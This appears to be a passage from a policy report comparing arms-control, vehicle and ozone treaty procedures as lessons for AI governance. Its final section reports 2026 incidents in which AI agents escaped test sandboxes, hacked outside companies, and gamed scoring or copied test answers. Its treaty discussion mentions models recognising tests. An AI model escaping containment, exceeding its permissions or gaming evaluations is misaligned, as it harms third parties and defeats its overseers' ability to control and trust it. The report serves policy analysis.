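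The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN Secretary-General had wanted one by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots called the result a "watered-down mandate".

### What the consensus rule changes

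Decisions under the weapons convention require consensus, so one state can block a proposal that all the others support. At this conference, the parties could not adopt an agenda or rules of procedure, and disagreements over procedure prevented them from formally reviewing the convention. The final document does not name the states that objected.

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, and on 29 October its disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the parties to move to negotiations on autonomous weapons. The US, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and China abstained. Three weeks later in Geneva, where opinion was similarly divided, the parties agreed only on the compromise.

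The rule also affected the technical work, because the expert group had to adopt its report by consensus. Any government represented there could veto a prohibition it disliked, and unlike the chairs of the EU Code of Practice, the group's Dutch chair could not overrule an objection. A vague passage in the report may therefore reflect a political objection as much as a scientific difficulty.

A state that blocks a protocol also prevents other states from making rules for themselves under the convention, even though the protocol would not bind the blocking state. That state might still have reason to object, since a widely accepted ban could make its weapons harder to sell or its use of them harder to defend.

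Defenders of consensus argue that rules are of little use if the leading military powers stay out. In a 2024 submission to the UN, Japan said that states with advanced technology needed to take part, and it preferred effective rules to legally binding ones. 日本時事新聞 points out that a protocol without the US, Russia, China and North Korea would bind Japan but leave its neighbours' weapons unregulated. However, waiting for these states lets them decide how long the rules are delayed.

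States can still reach agreement by consensus. Under the same convention, they banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before anyone had used them, and by May 2026 the protocol had 111 parties. It also sets a measurable threshold for serious loss of sight, which is visual acuity below 20/200. But governments probably gave up much less by banning a weapon that no army relied on than they would by limiting autonomy in weapons today.

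### Would better specifications have changed the result?

Better specifications could have answered some of the objections. For instance, a government may hesitate to ban "unpredictable" weapons if it cannot tell which of its own weapons the ban would cover. A specification could define unpredictability as the rate at which a weapon attacks something outside its assigned target types, and set the trial conditions and the highest acceptable rate.

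Such a test would be demanding, and the science is not fully ready for it. To show with 95% confidence that a weapon makes this kind of error in fewer than one attack in a thousand, testers would need about 3,000 independent trials without an error. The result would hold only for conditions like those in the trials, and an enemy would try to create different ones with camouflage, decoys or jamming.

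The experts' measures are also hard to verify. Each state is meant to apply them to its own forces, and a rival could not easily check a drone's software or a commander's orders. A state that expects others to cheat has a reason to refuse a binding rule even if it accepts every definition in it.

Even so, better specifications would probably not have changed the November result. The US proposed to spend several more years writing a document, provided it was not binding, and did not ask for a clearer definition as a condition of negotiating a protocol. Its claim that nobody had shown a need for new limits is partly about evidence, so trials or battlefield data might weaken it, but the states with the best data are those that build and use the weapons. The delegations that rejected the word "negotiate" objected to where the process might lead, and a better test would not have removed that objection.

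The talks also give little support to the idea that findings fail to become binding commitments for lack of an institution. The weapons convention had a forum, a chair, regular meetings and an agreed set of elements. Reluctance to be bound explains the result better, at least for the US and Russia. However, weapons are an unusually hard case because governments regard them as essential to their security. A rule on how companies test chatbots might meet less resistance, but one on AI systems that can also carry out cyberattacks could meet much the same objections.

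A specification could have more influence on the text due in 2028. If the experts agree on workable limits on area, duration and targets, armed forces can adopt them without a treaty, and states that want binding rules will have a more precise draft. The group's recommendation on legal form will again require consensus. If the group can't reach it, supporters could take the draft to the General Assembly, which Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) describes as a possible negotiating forum. A majority there could complete a treaty but could not make the US or Russia join.

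## The nuclear test ban and its seismic experts

In the nuclear test talks of the 1950s, the United States demanded an agreed monitoring system before it would give up testing. At the autonomous weapons conference, it did not ask for a better test before it would negotiate a binding treaty. The nuclear talks are the main precedent for settling a technical specification first. They began in 1958, but states did not complete the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, until 1996, and it has still not entered into force.

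The talks grew out of public fear of radioactive fallout. In 1954, a US hydrogen bomb test contaminated a Japanese fishing boat and killed one man. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) describes how the two superpowers disagreed about whether the test ban or the controls should come first. The Soviet Union wanted to stop testing and set up controls later, because it feared that inspectors would spy. The US wanted the controls first, because it thought a closed society could test in secret.

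### The network of 1958

Scientists from both sides met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958 at what became known as the Conference of Experts. President Eisenhower had called such studies "the necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect". According to Richards and Zavales, the Soviets took this to mean that a treaty would follow, while the Americans expected the experts to find out whether a treaty was feasible.

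The experts agreed fairly easily on how to detect tests in the air and the sea, which give off sound waves, radio signals or radioactive debris. Deep underground tests were harder because only their seismic waves reach distant instruments, and earthquakes produce seismic waves too. The experts had data from just one contained underground explosion, the Rainier test in Nevada in 1957. Its yield was 1.7 kilotons, the energy of 1,700 tons of TNT.

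The experts chose to tell explosions from earthquakes by "first motion". An explosion pushes the surrounding rock outwards, so the ground at every distant station should first move up. In an earthquake, the ground at some stations should first move down.

The number of stations depended on the smallest explosion the network had to identify. The Americans calculated that identifying 90% of one-kiloton events would take about 650 stations, while the Soviets proposed 100 to 110. Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, written for US intelligence officers, describes the compromise. The Western side suggested designing for five kilotons instead of one, which reduced its estimate to between 160 and 170 land stations. The Soviets thought 130 would do but accepted the Western figure. They also accepted the principle of inspections, which were necessary because 20 to 100 earthquakes a year would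 still look like explosions of five kilotons or more.

The experts did not settle who would order an inspection. The West wanted one after every suspicious event, and the Soviets wanted a commission to decide each case, with a veto for every member.

Scoville came away believing that the Soviets did not plan to cheat. They had pressed for a network that could identify one-kiloton tests, and a government planning secret tests would have welcomed a less sensitive one.

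### New data and the muffled explosion

Diplomats began negotiating on 31 October 1958. In January, the US told the Soviets that a new series of underground tests, Hardtack II, had made the experts' conclusions look too optimistic. The proposed network would reliably identify only explosions of about 20 kilotons or more, not five. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress that each year 100 to 500 earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions.

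These estimates rested on usable seismic data from only two of the eight underground explosions in the series. A US panel under Lloyd Berkner acknowledged "the limitations of that small sample" in the State Department's *Report of the Panel on Seismic Improvement*. By the early 1970s, seismologists had found that the true number of such earthquakes in the two countries was close to zero.

Albert Latter, a physicist at the research organisation RAND, argued that a state could muffle a test by exploding the bomb in an underground cavity. If the cavity was large enough, the surrounding rock would spring back instead of deforming permanently, and the seismic signal might shrink by a factor of up to 300. The Berkner panel thought a tenfold reduction in apparent yield more likely, but even that would make a 20-kiloton test look like a 2-kiloton one.

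The Soviets eventually granted that the theory was sound but said nobody had shown it would work. Putting it into practice was difficult. In 1962, US researchers planned a $3.2 million cavity for an explosion of only 100 tons. By 1965 they had spent more than that without starting construction, even though they did not need to keep the work secret.

The Soviets also refused to consider the Hardtack data, arguing that the seismometers were not the kind the Geneva experts had specified. Time magazine reported that the US regretted having proposed the network, while the Soviets had embraced it as if it were their own idea. The agreed specification gave the side that liked it a reason to resist new evidence. A second technical working group, in late 1959, could not agree on the new data, and the Soviet, British and American experts each attached their own conclusions to its report.

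Better seismology would not have settled every dispute. *Deadlock at Geneva*, a newspaper report from February 1959, describes an argument over who should staff the stations. The West insisted on international staff. The Soviets asked how they could know that these staff would not cover up for the US and Britain.

### Vela Uniform and the partial ban

The Berkner panel recommended spending about $18 million a year on improving seismology, which had previously received about $0.7 million a year in national support. The government provided the money through Vela Uniform, the seismic part of Project Vela. Vela Uniform paid for experiments and a worldwide network of about 125 standard stations, which also helped geologists understand how the continents move.

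In February 1960, the US proposed to ban only those underground tests that produced a seismic magnitude of 4.75 or more, and to lower the threshold as joint research improved detection methods. The Soviets accepted the threshold in March, provided that both sides also temporarily suspended smaller tests. Neither side knew how large an explosion the threshold would allow, because seismologists estimate a test's yield in kilotons from its magnitude, and the relation between the two depends on the local rock.

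| Relation between magnitude and yield | Where it comes from | Yield at magnitude 4.75 |
|---|---|---|
| m = 3.9 + ⅔ log Y | US assumption around 1960 | About 19 kilotons |
| m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y | Later research on the Nevada test site | About 10 kilotons |
| m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y | Later research on the main Soviet test site | About 2.5 kilotons |

The same magnitude limit would therefore have let the United States conduct tests about four times as large as the Soviet Union's. The threshold was precise and measurable, but it limited ground movement, while the negotiators cared about the size of the bomb.

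The two governments never agreed on the number of inspections. By 1962, data from Vela suggested that only 10 to 15 unidentified events above magnitude 4.75 would occur in the Soviet Union each year. Kennedy asked for 8 to 10 inspections a year, and Khrushchev offered 2 or 3. If there were 12 such events in a year, and one was a secret test that inspectors would recognise on site, three randomly chosen inspections would have a 25% chance of finding it and eight would have a 67% chance. Seismologists could estimate these odds but could not determine what chance of detection was good enough.

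In July 1963, the two governments and Britain gave up on a comprehensive ban and prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty contained no monitoring system, because each side could detect such tests with its own instruments. The US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19, after the military had made its support conditional on extensive underground testing. Over the next three decades, states carried out more than 1,500 underground tests.

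First motion had proved an unreliable way to identify explosions, because background noise often hides which way the ground moves first. A better method was just emerging. In 1963, researchers reported that most of the earthquakes they had studied produced surface waves 5 to 10 times larger than explosions of otherwise similar size did. By the late 1960s, with this method and better instruments, monitoring had reached the standard the US had wanted in 1963. Richards and Zavales add that the 1958 network, which was never built, would have done about ten times better than that standard.

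Some independent evidence supports their view that monitoring was better than officials believed. According to the Norwegian research institute PRIO, researchers after the Cold War compared data from a large, US-funded group of seismometers in Norway with US and Soviet test records, and found that the seismometers had registered every test in those records. The advisers of 1963 could not have known this, but their caution helped prevent a comprehensive ban.

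### The Group of Scientific Experts

Experts continued to meet occasionally in Geneva. Console (2025) recalls in *The GSE Story* that two researchers at Sweden's defence research institute, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, decided after a 1973 meeting that occasional meetings would never produce results. Sweden proposed a standing group (Conference of the Committee on Disarmament, 1976). In July 1976 the conference, the main forum for disarmament talks, set up the Group of Scientific Experts.

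Governments asked the group only to specify a network of seismic stations, the links for exchanging their data, and the centres that would process it. The group did not have to decide whether to ban tests or how much cheating to tolerate. For political reasons, it also had to leave out other detection methods. Dahlman (2013), in *How Can Science Support a Process Towards a World Free of Nuclear Weapons?*, stresses that the work did not replace negotiations or commit anyone to start them. A government that opposed a ban could therefore take part without giving anything up.

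The members came from both sides of the Cold War. The US, the Soviet Union, Britain, both German states, India and Pakistan all took part in the early sessions, and countries outside the conference, such as Norway and Australia, joined by invitation. A Chinese expert was attending by 1986. The group met for only about four weeks a year, but hundreds of people worked on stations and software in their own countries. It had only two chairmen in 20 years, which is unusual because the chair of an international organisation normally rotates.

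By 1978, the group had proposed a network of more than 50 stations, an international data exchange and international data centres. The technology of the time severely limited what the group could test. Stations reported their measurements by telex, and experts requested full recordings only for events of special interest. The group adopted new technology as it became available and ran three large trials, mostly on natural earthquakes.

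| Trial | Participation | What the experts tried out |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 75 stations in 37 countries | Sending basic measurements to data centres in Moscow, Stockholm and Washington |
| 1991 | Similar to 1984 | Exchanging digital recordings, with a fourth centre in Canberra and direct links between the centres |
| 1995 to 2000 | 43 primary and 90 auxiliary stations, in a trial involving 60 countries | Running a single data centre near Washington, with primary stations sending data continuously and auxiliary stations on request |

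The 1991 trial led to the last major changes in the design: the division into two kinds of station and the move to a single centre. When governments opened treaty negotiations in January 1994, the negotiators' mandate, which the Acronym Institute reproduces, required them to take the group's work into account. The treaty provides for 50 primary seismic stations, 120 auxiliary stations and one International Data Centre. Its networks for detecting radioactive particles and sound waves in air and water follow the same model.

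People and software also moved from the group to the treaty's organisation. Dahlman, the group's second chairman, led the verification work of the treaty's preparatory commission until 2006, according to the Asan Institute. The trial's data centre kept running until early 2000, and engineers then transferred its software to the permanent centre in Vienna. The treaty's drafters thus had a system that dozens of governments had helped to build and run. Dahlman has an interest in the group's reputation, but the close match between the 1978 design and the treaty supports his account.

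### Did the technology make the treaty possible?

Good monitoring does not seem to have been enough to bring about a test ban. By the late 1960s, monitoring met what the US had asked for in 1963, but the treaty came almost 30 years later. Britain, the US and the Soviet Union suspended another attempt to negotiate a ban in 1980, after the expert group had published its basic design for a monitoring system.

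Politics changed much more than seismology in the years just before the treaty. The Cold War ended, the Soviet Union held its last test in 1990, and the US held its last in 1992. The Acronym Institute's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1996) reports that in December 1993, 156 states in the UN General Assembly unanimously supported negotiations. Some governments wanted to finish the talks before a 1995 conference on extending the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

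Governments also had reasons to keep testing that monitoring could not remove. In 1958, a US working group could not agree on whether halting tests would be a net military advantage or disadvantage, according to a document published by the US State Department. Under President Carter, officials studied how others might evade a ban, but they also planned how to keep American weapons reliable without tests.

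The Senate's 1999 vote is further evidence against the strong claim. Senators rejected the treaty 51 to 48, although the prototype data centre had been running for nearly five years. Opponents doubted that the US could verify the ban or maintain its weapons under it. The treaty can enter into force only when 44 named states have ratified it, and several of them, including the US, have not. *Unfinished Business* (2009), published by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, attributes the delay to "political and institutional obstacles".

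Trusted monitoring probably made it easier to turn political will into a test ban treaty, but it did not create that will. In the early 1960s, the leaders of all three governments apparently wanted a comprehensive ban, and distrust of the monitoring helped to prevent one. In the 1990s, negotiators had a tested monitoring design and needed less than three years to complete a treaty.

### Should states agree on a specification first?

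Supporters of a precondition can point to the Biological Weapons Convention, one of five other sets of international security arrangements that Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) compared in *Governing dual-use technologies* to draw lessons for AI. The convention has no formal process for inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons until defectors exposed the programme. Wasil and colleagues conclude that effective verification will probably be a necessary foundation for any international AI agreement.

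The main objection is that a government can always ask for better verification. No level of monitoring would have detected every possible explosion, so opponents in the test ban talks could always describe a smaller or better-hidden one. After three decades of talks, *In Pursuit of a Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (Schmalberger, 1991) concluded that the verification issue could be used "to hide a lack of political will".

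Richards and Zavales identify a related problem in the US panel that studied monitoring before the Geneva conference. Its scientists had to evaluate what seismometers could detect, and this easily turned into judging whether that capability was acceptable, which is a political question. When an agreement has a technical precondition, a political judgement of this kind can be hidden in the technical report.

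States could reduce the risk of delay by deciding in advance what standard a verification method must meet. The US had a standard in 1963, but no agreement obliged anyone to resume negotiations once seismologists had met it. A better precondition would name the measure, the acceptable error rate and a review date, and would commit governments to negotiate if the method passed. A government could still refuse to negotiate, but it would have to do so openly.

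States could also begin with whatever they can already check, as the US proposal of February 1960 would have done. For AI, this might mean first requiring tests for well-understood capabilities, then adding duties as researchers develop reliable tests for deception. The partial ban shows the danger of this approach. It greatly reduced fallout, but tests moved underground and weapons development continued.

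### Research or political will?

A LessWrong post cites Vela Uniform as a model for AI research. Its author argues that policymakers have no regular way to direct researchers towards the solutions a particular law needs, so nobody may produce them. The post proposes an organisation that would ask policymakers what they want to regulate, have a technical team work out how to do it, and return with a ready-to-use proposal. The author admits that such a team might start too early and work on the wrong questions.

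A commenter replied that policymakers can already ask for research and that the main problem is that they do not understand or prioritise AI risks. The EU's AI Office, for example, asked for evaluations and benchmarks to help enforce the AI Act, and many organisations applied to produce them. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, the commenter's fuller case, argues that governments could already apply known best practices. The commenter's rough estimate is that at least a third of the policymakers they had met in international forums fell below the lowest level of awareness on the post's scale. These are one campaigner's impressions, and the commenter accepts that some research useful for the EU Code of Practice came too slowly.

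The first author answered that support for regulation was growing, but that governments might not be able to use that support if researchers waited for it before starting work. The AI Office's request was a one-time exercise, whereas the author wanted policymakers and researchers to exchange ideas continuously.

The test ban gives each side some support. Within a decade, Vela's researchers delivered roughly what officials had asked for, but underground testing continued, which favours the view that political will matters more. However, the expert group had been working for nearly 18 years when treaty negotiations opened, and its design was ready by then. Since nobody can predict when governments will become willing, it makes sense to start lengthy research before they are.

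The answer also depends on what the rule covers. Political will matters more for AI-generated sexual abuse imagery, where the methods are fairly mature, while research matters more for hidden objectives, which no test can yet reliably detect.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Governments ran the nuclear weapons programmes and employed many of the people who knew how to monitor them. VERTIC's *Science a force multiplier for disarmament* (2019) describes how Sweden's defence research institute, which had once worked on a nuclear weapon, began advising the country's disarmament negotiators in 1972. In AI, private companies build the most advanced systems and employ many of the leading experts. A government setting up a similar expert group for AI would have to recruit from these companies or rely on their cooperation, and the companies would have a commercial interest in the group's conclusions.

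AI also has no equivalent of the seismic wave, which scientists in other countries can record after an underground explosion without the testing state's permission. A company can train a dangerous model without producing any signal that would show a foreign laboratory what the model can do. Proposals to monitor chips and data centres are meant to fill part of this gap, but many would need access or cooperation from the state concerned, and the Soviet Union resisted this kind of access in the 1950s.

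Seismologists also had a stable subject. The physics of earthquakes and explosions did not change between 1978 and 1996, so the group could keep its basic design while its computers improved. Even so, Dahlman warned that a monitoring system fixed by treaty could become obsolete as other scientific networks improved. AI tests go out of date much sooner, so an AI treaty would need a much faster way to replace them.

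The trials may be the easiest part to copy. Because the experts practised on earthquakes, rival states could compare methods without revealing anything about their weapons. AI safety institutes could do something similar with open-weight models. Laboratories in Washington, Beijing and London could run the same test on the same model and compare results before any government had agreed to a treaty. They would still have to show that the method worked on more capable models whose weights companies do not release.

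## How vehicle and ozone treaties update their technical rules

Two older treaty systems let their parties replace technical rules without a new round of ratification. An AI treaty that relied on tests would need to allow this too. Under a 1958 agreement on vehicles, governments vote on technical rules drafted by regulators and engineers, and a new rule binds every party that does not opt out. Under the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, a qualified majority can tighten the limits on listed chemicals for all parties, including those that vote against the change.

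### From working group to binding vehicle rule

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, or WP.29, is a UN body in Geneva. According to Sidley's *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026), government representatives from several dozen countries, including the US, China, Japan and all EU members, meet there. Informal working groups of regulators and car industry engineers do most of the drafting. A draft then goes to one of six specialised working parties and on to WP.29, where the parties to the relevant treaty vote on it. Governments therefore make the final decision, unlike in the EU's drafting groups, where the expert chairs settled the text.

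The European Commission's *Annex to the Council Decision* (2015) contains Revision 3, the latest version of the 1958 Agreement. Each UN Regulation under the Agreement must set out technical requirements, the test methods that show whether a vehicle meets them, and the conditions for approving it, so all three are in one legal text.

| | New UN Regulation | Amendment to a UN Regulation |
|---|---|---|
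| Who votes | All parties to the Agreement | The parties that apply the regulation |
| Majority needed | Four fifths of those present and voting | Four fifths of those present and voting |
| What can still stop it | Objections from more than a fifth of the parties within six months | Objections from more than a fifth of the parties applying the regulation within six months |
| Whom it binds | Every party that has not objected or declined to apply it | Every party applying the regulation, even one that objected |

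A government can opt out of a new regulation by sending a notice. Once it applies the regulation, it can no longer veto later changes. To avoid a change it dislikes, it has to stop applying the whole regulation, which requires a year's notice.

Governments moved to this system gradually. Under the original United Nations text, a regulation bound only parties that expressly accepted it. A revision that the United Nations (1994) circulated to governments treated silence as consent unless more than a third of the parties objected. Revision 3 lowered that threshold to a fifth and, as RoadSafe reports, raised the voting majority from two thirds to four fifths. The Agreement itself is much harder to change than its regulations. According to the United Nations' *Proposal for Revision 3 of the Agreement* (2016), a single objection would have blocked Revision 3.

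The main duty under the Agreement is mutual recognition. When one party's authority approves a type of vehicle under a UN Regulation, every other party applying that regulation must allow it onto its market without testing it again. Parties can keep their own national rules as an alternative, so each state's own law determines whether it must keep vehicles without this approval off the road.

If an approved vehicle turns out not to meet the technical requirements, other parties can ban its sale until the manufacturer fixes the fault. The authority that approved the vehicle normally has to withdraw the approval if the fix takes more than three months.

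### Regulation 157 and the lane-keeping formula

Regulation 157 was the first rule on automated driving to go through this procedure. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane and drive it without the driver's constant attention. WP.29 adopted it in June 2020, and it took effect in January 2021. It originally allowed these systems only at speeds up to 60 km/h, on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions of traffic.

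Within these limits, the drafters could write very exact requirements. One concerns a slower vehicle that cuts in ahead. If the other driver's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds and the other vehicle keeps its speed, the automated car must avoid a collision whenever

time to collision > v / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds,

where v is the difference in speed in metres per second. The formula describes a car that reacts after 0.35 seconds and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. If the automated car is 10 metres per second (36 km/h) faster, the limit is about 1.2 seconds, or a gap of 12 metres. Two laboratories can stage this manoeuvre on a track and should agree on whether the car passed.

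In June 2022, WP.29 amended the regulation to allow speeds of up to 130 km/h and automated lane changes. The amendment took effect the following January without any parliament having to ratify it.

### The 2026 regulation on automated driving systems

The next set of rules covers systems that do all the driving on the kinds of road the manufacturer designed them for. WP.29 adopted these rules in two votes on 24 June 2026, according to *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report in The Korea Herald. In one vote, more than half of the 1958 Agreement's 62 parties took part and unanimously approved a UN Regulation. In the other, 13 countries, including the US, China and Canada, added the same requirements to a separate 1998 agreement.

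The overall standard, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026) describes it, is that a system must be free from unreasonable safety risk and drive at least as well as a competent and careful human. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), from a website that tracks vehicle rules, and WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describe the evidence that manufacturers must produce:

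- an audited safety management system covering the whole life of the driving system
- results from simulation, test tracks and real roads, with evidence that the simulation is credible
- a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system can drive safely
- monitoring and reports after the vehicles are on the road, using data that each vehicle records

GlobalAutoRegs reports that a late change to the draft also requires manufacturers to document the limitations of each simulation tool. Authorities can run their own track tests to confirm a manufacturer's claims.

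These rules rely much less on fixed tests than Regulation 157 did. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the informal working group, told WP.29 in March 2026 that the drafts depended more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests (GlobalAutoRegs). The reason is that engineers can write a formula for a vehicle cutting in on a motorway, but not for every situation that can arise in a city.

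Counting crashes would take too long. Suppose careful drivers have one fatal crash in every 100 million kilometres. To show with 95% confidence that a system does better, testers would need about 300 million kilometres without a fatal crash. A hundred cars each driving 1,000 kilometres a day would take more than eight years to cover that distance, and the manufacturer would probably have changed the software many times by then.

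A safety case can combine many kinds of evidence, but the approving authority has to judge whether the argument is convincing, which makes mutual recognition harder. When the working party discussed the draft in January 2026, Switzerland asked whether a paragraph on the powers of approval authorities would also apply to authorities in countries that receive an approved vehicle. Britain's representative replied that it applied only to the authority granting the approval. A receiving country must therefore rely on a foreign regulator's judgment of the safety case, and it would find a lenient judgment much harder to challenge than a failed brake test.

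### Whom the driving rules bind

The UN Regulation does not bind anyone yet. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft, provisionally numbered 185, on 30 July, so they have six months, until the end of January 2027, to object. At least 13 of the 62 parties would have to object to stop it, which is unlikely after a unanimous vote. Unless that happens, it will bind the parties that have not opted out.

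The US, China and Canada are outside the 1958 Agreement and have accepted much weaker obligations under the 1998 agreement. Each party is expected to start a national process for putting a global regulation into its own law. A party can decline if it gives WP.29 its reason in writing, according to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from NHTSA, the US road safety agency. The 1998 agreement also doesn't provide for mutual recognition. China is already writing mandatory national standards with more detailed requirements, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026).

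The 1998 agreement requires consensus for a new global regulation, so one government could have blocked the text, as in the weapons talks. None did, perhaps partly because voting in favour committed a government to very little. China had also led the drafting of core parts of the text and shared data from its own tests.

The votes and notices took little of the total time. NHTSA says work on the draft goes back five years, and Canada's representative said the first discussions took place a decade ago. Amending existing rules is faster. At the June session, WP.29 also amended roughly 90 other UN regulations so that they would still make sense for vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals.

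The drafters already expect to revise the new rules. Their informal working group sought another three years, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS informal group status report to GRVA* (2026). Amendments under discussion include an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet at once (GlobalAutoRegs). The motoring federation FIA called the rules the beginning of an evolving framework, not a definitive validation of the technology (*First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*).

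### The Montreal Protocol's panels and adjustments

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits the production and consumption of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Every UN member state has ratified it. Article 6 requires the parties to reassess the treaty's controls at least every four years, using reports from three expert panels, which do not set the limits themselves. The panels cover the science of the ozone layer, the environmental effects of its loss, and technology and economics. Governments learn from the technology reports, which industry engineers help write, whether substitutes for a chemical exist and what they cost.

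Article 2 of the Montreal Protocol allows governments to tighten the limits on a listed chemical by "adjustment". The treaty's secretariat must send out a proposal at least six months before the meeting that decides on it. The parties first try to reach consensus. If they fail, they can adopt the adjustment by two thirds of those present and voting, provided that this includes majorities of both the developing and the developed countries. The adjustment normally takes effect six months after the UN formally notifies the parties, and it binds them all. In practice they have adopted adjustments by consensus, but a reluctant government negotiates knowing that the others could outvote it.

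In late 1991, the scientific panel reported the first evidence of significant ozone losses in spring and summer at middle latitudes, which include populated regions. The parties had already agreed to end CFC production by 2000. In Copenhagen in November 1992, they adjusted the end date for developed countries to 1 January 1996, with exemptions for essential uses. The adjustment became binding on 22 September 1993, about two years after the panel's finding.

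At the same meeting, the parties also decided to control some chemicals that were not yet on the list, including the pesticide methyl bromide. This required a formal amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. The amendment entered into force in June 1994, but China did not ratify it until 2003. The adjustment procedure is fast because states have already agreed to control the chemical and only have to decide the amount and the date.

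The new science was only one reason for the speed. The US had announced in February 1992 that it would end CFC production by the end of 1995, and chemical companies were developing substitutes. The procedure quickly required everyone to do what the leading producer countries already intended to do, but it might have been much slower if those countries had strongly opposed the change.

### What would carry over to general-purpose AI

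Both treaties regulate things that are fairly easy to define. An official can look up whether a chemical is on the Montreal Protocol's list. Automated driving is harder to define, but it is one task, and regulators can compare it with a careful human driver. A general-purpose model has no single task, and there is no obvious human standard for the risk that it might deceive its testers. A treaty could still cover narrower subjects, such as whether a model can carry out a defined type of cyberattack.

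The ozone treaty also has an agreed unit. Governments multiply the tonnes of each chemical by its ozone-depleting potential, which measures how much damage a tonne does compared with a tonne of CFC-11. Halon 1301, a fire-extinguishing gas, has a value of 10, so 100 tonnes of it count as 1,000 tonnes of CFC-11. Scientists can partly check the reported figures by sampling the air. In 2018, they found that CFC-11 emissions had been rising for several years, although production should have stopped. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China.

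The nearest equivalent for AI is the amount of computation used in training, which can be counted but is only a proxy for danger. Nobody has a unit that governments could use to add a model's hacking ability to its tendency to deceive.

An agreed vehicle test can fail if the car's software detects it, a problem that AI researchers would recognise from their own tests. In 2015, Volkswagen admitted that software in about 11 million diesel cars could detect a laboratory emissions test and reduce pollution while the test lasted. Researchers had noticed the difference by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments, and the EU later added road tests to its approval rules. Outsiders could run these checks because anyone can buy a car, but they cannot do the same with an AI model that its developer has not released. A model may also learn to recognise tests without being programmed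 to.

Carmakers take part in WP.29 because one approval can open many markets. AFP reports that they had feared countries would block vehicles built to another country's rules. In November 2026, Mercedes-Benz said harmonised rules could help it offer a driver-assistance system in other countries, according to CNA's *Mercedes gets German approval for assisted point-to-point driving*. Chemical companies also had a commercial reason to accept controls, because a ban on CFCs created a market for substitutes.

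AI developers gain much less from mutual recognition, because most countries let them offer a chatbot without any approval. If several large markets required safety tests before release, developers would have a reason to want one test that all those markets accepted. An AI version of the 1958 Agreement would therefore probably have to come after national laws that require testing. Like the AI Act, it would also do little about models that a company or an army keeps for its own use.

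The procedure for changing rules is the easiest part to copy, because it depends on how states draft the treaty, not on the technology. A treaty could put its test methods in an annex and let a qualified majority replace them, but require ratification for any new duty.

A new test can make a rule stricter even if the threshold stays the same. Suppose a treaty bans the release of any model that succeeds in more than 10% of attempts at a set of cyberattacks. If testers then adopt better tools and a model's success rate rises from 6% to 14%, releasing it becomes illegal even though it is no more capable than before. Governments that want a say over how strict the rule is would also want a say over changes to the test. An opt-out like that of the 1958 Agreement would make joining easier for them, but a state with advanced AI companies could use it to leave whenever a test became inconvenient.

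These procedures may also be too slow for AI tests. An update would take at least a year, with six months' notice before a vote and another six months before the change takes effect. At the pace the UN's AI panel cited, the length of software tasks that leading systems can complete would double roughly two or three times in that period. A treaty could shorten the notice periods for test methods, or let a technical body replace a compromised test immediately and have governments confirm the change later.

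## From the AI containment failures of 2026 to the Paris statement

Less than four months after AI agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026, six governments and several AI companies signed a joint statement in Paris that covers such incidents. By comparison, governments would need about a year to replace a test, even under a fast treaty procedure. Signing the statement was voluntary, however, and the signatories left the technical measures for later.

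### What happened in the tests

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision. To test whether agents can hack, developers place them in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep them away from real systems. These sandboxes failed in several tests in 2026.

The best-known failure occurred in July, when two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, escaped a restricted test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software (InfoCom, *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές*, 2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), published in August, reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the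 agents seemed to be trying mainly to work out how the test was scored.

Other developers reported failures too. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three cases in which its Claude models had broken into real companies. A testing partner's environment had stayed connected to the internet by mistake. Harmful software from one of the models reached 15 outside systems. Two of the companies learned of the break-ins from Anthropic. In August, Meta confirmed a similar breach with a similar cause. A model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI got around its sandbox limits and copied test answers from GitHub, a code-sharing website.

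In July, Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in its own tests. They occurred in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%, though with so few runs the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 15%. Anthropic's review found three cases, or one in about 47,000 runs. The two rates are compatible because Anthropic's cases were break-ins at real companies, while the institute counted any action the agent had no permission to take.

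A regulator that wanted to set a limit would have to choose between these measures and decide whether an agent that takes ten unsanctioned actions in one run has failed once or ten times. A reporting rule raises the same difficulty. Moonshot might have had nothing to report under a rule that covered only break-ins at other organisations, but a rule that covered every escape from a sandbox would require developers to report Moonshot's case and perhaps many harmless ones.

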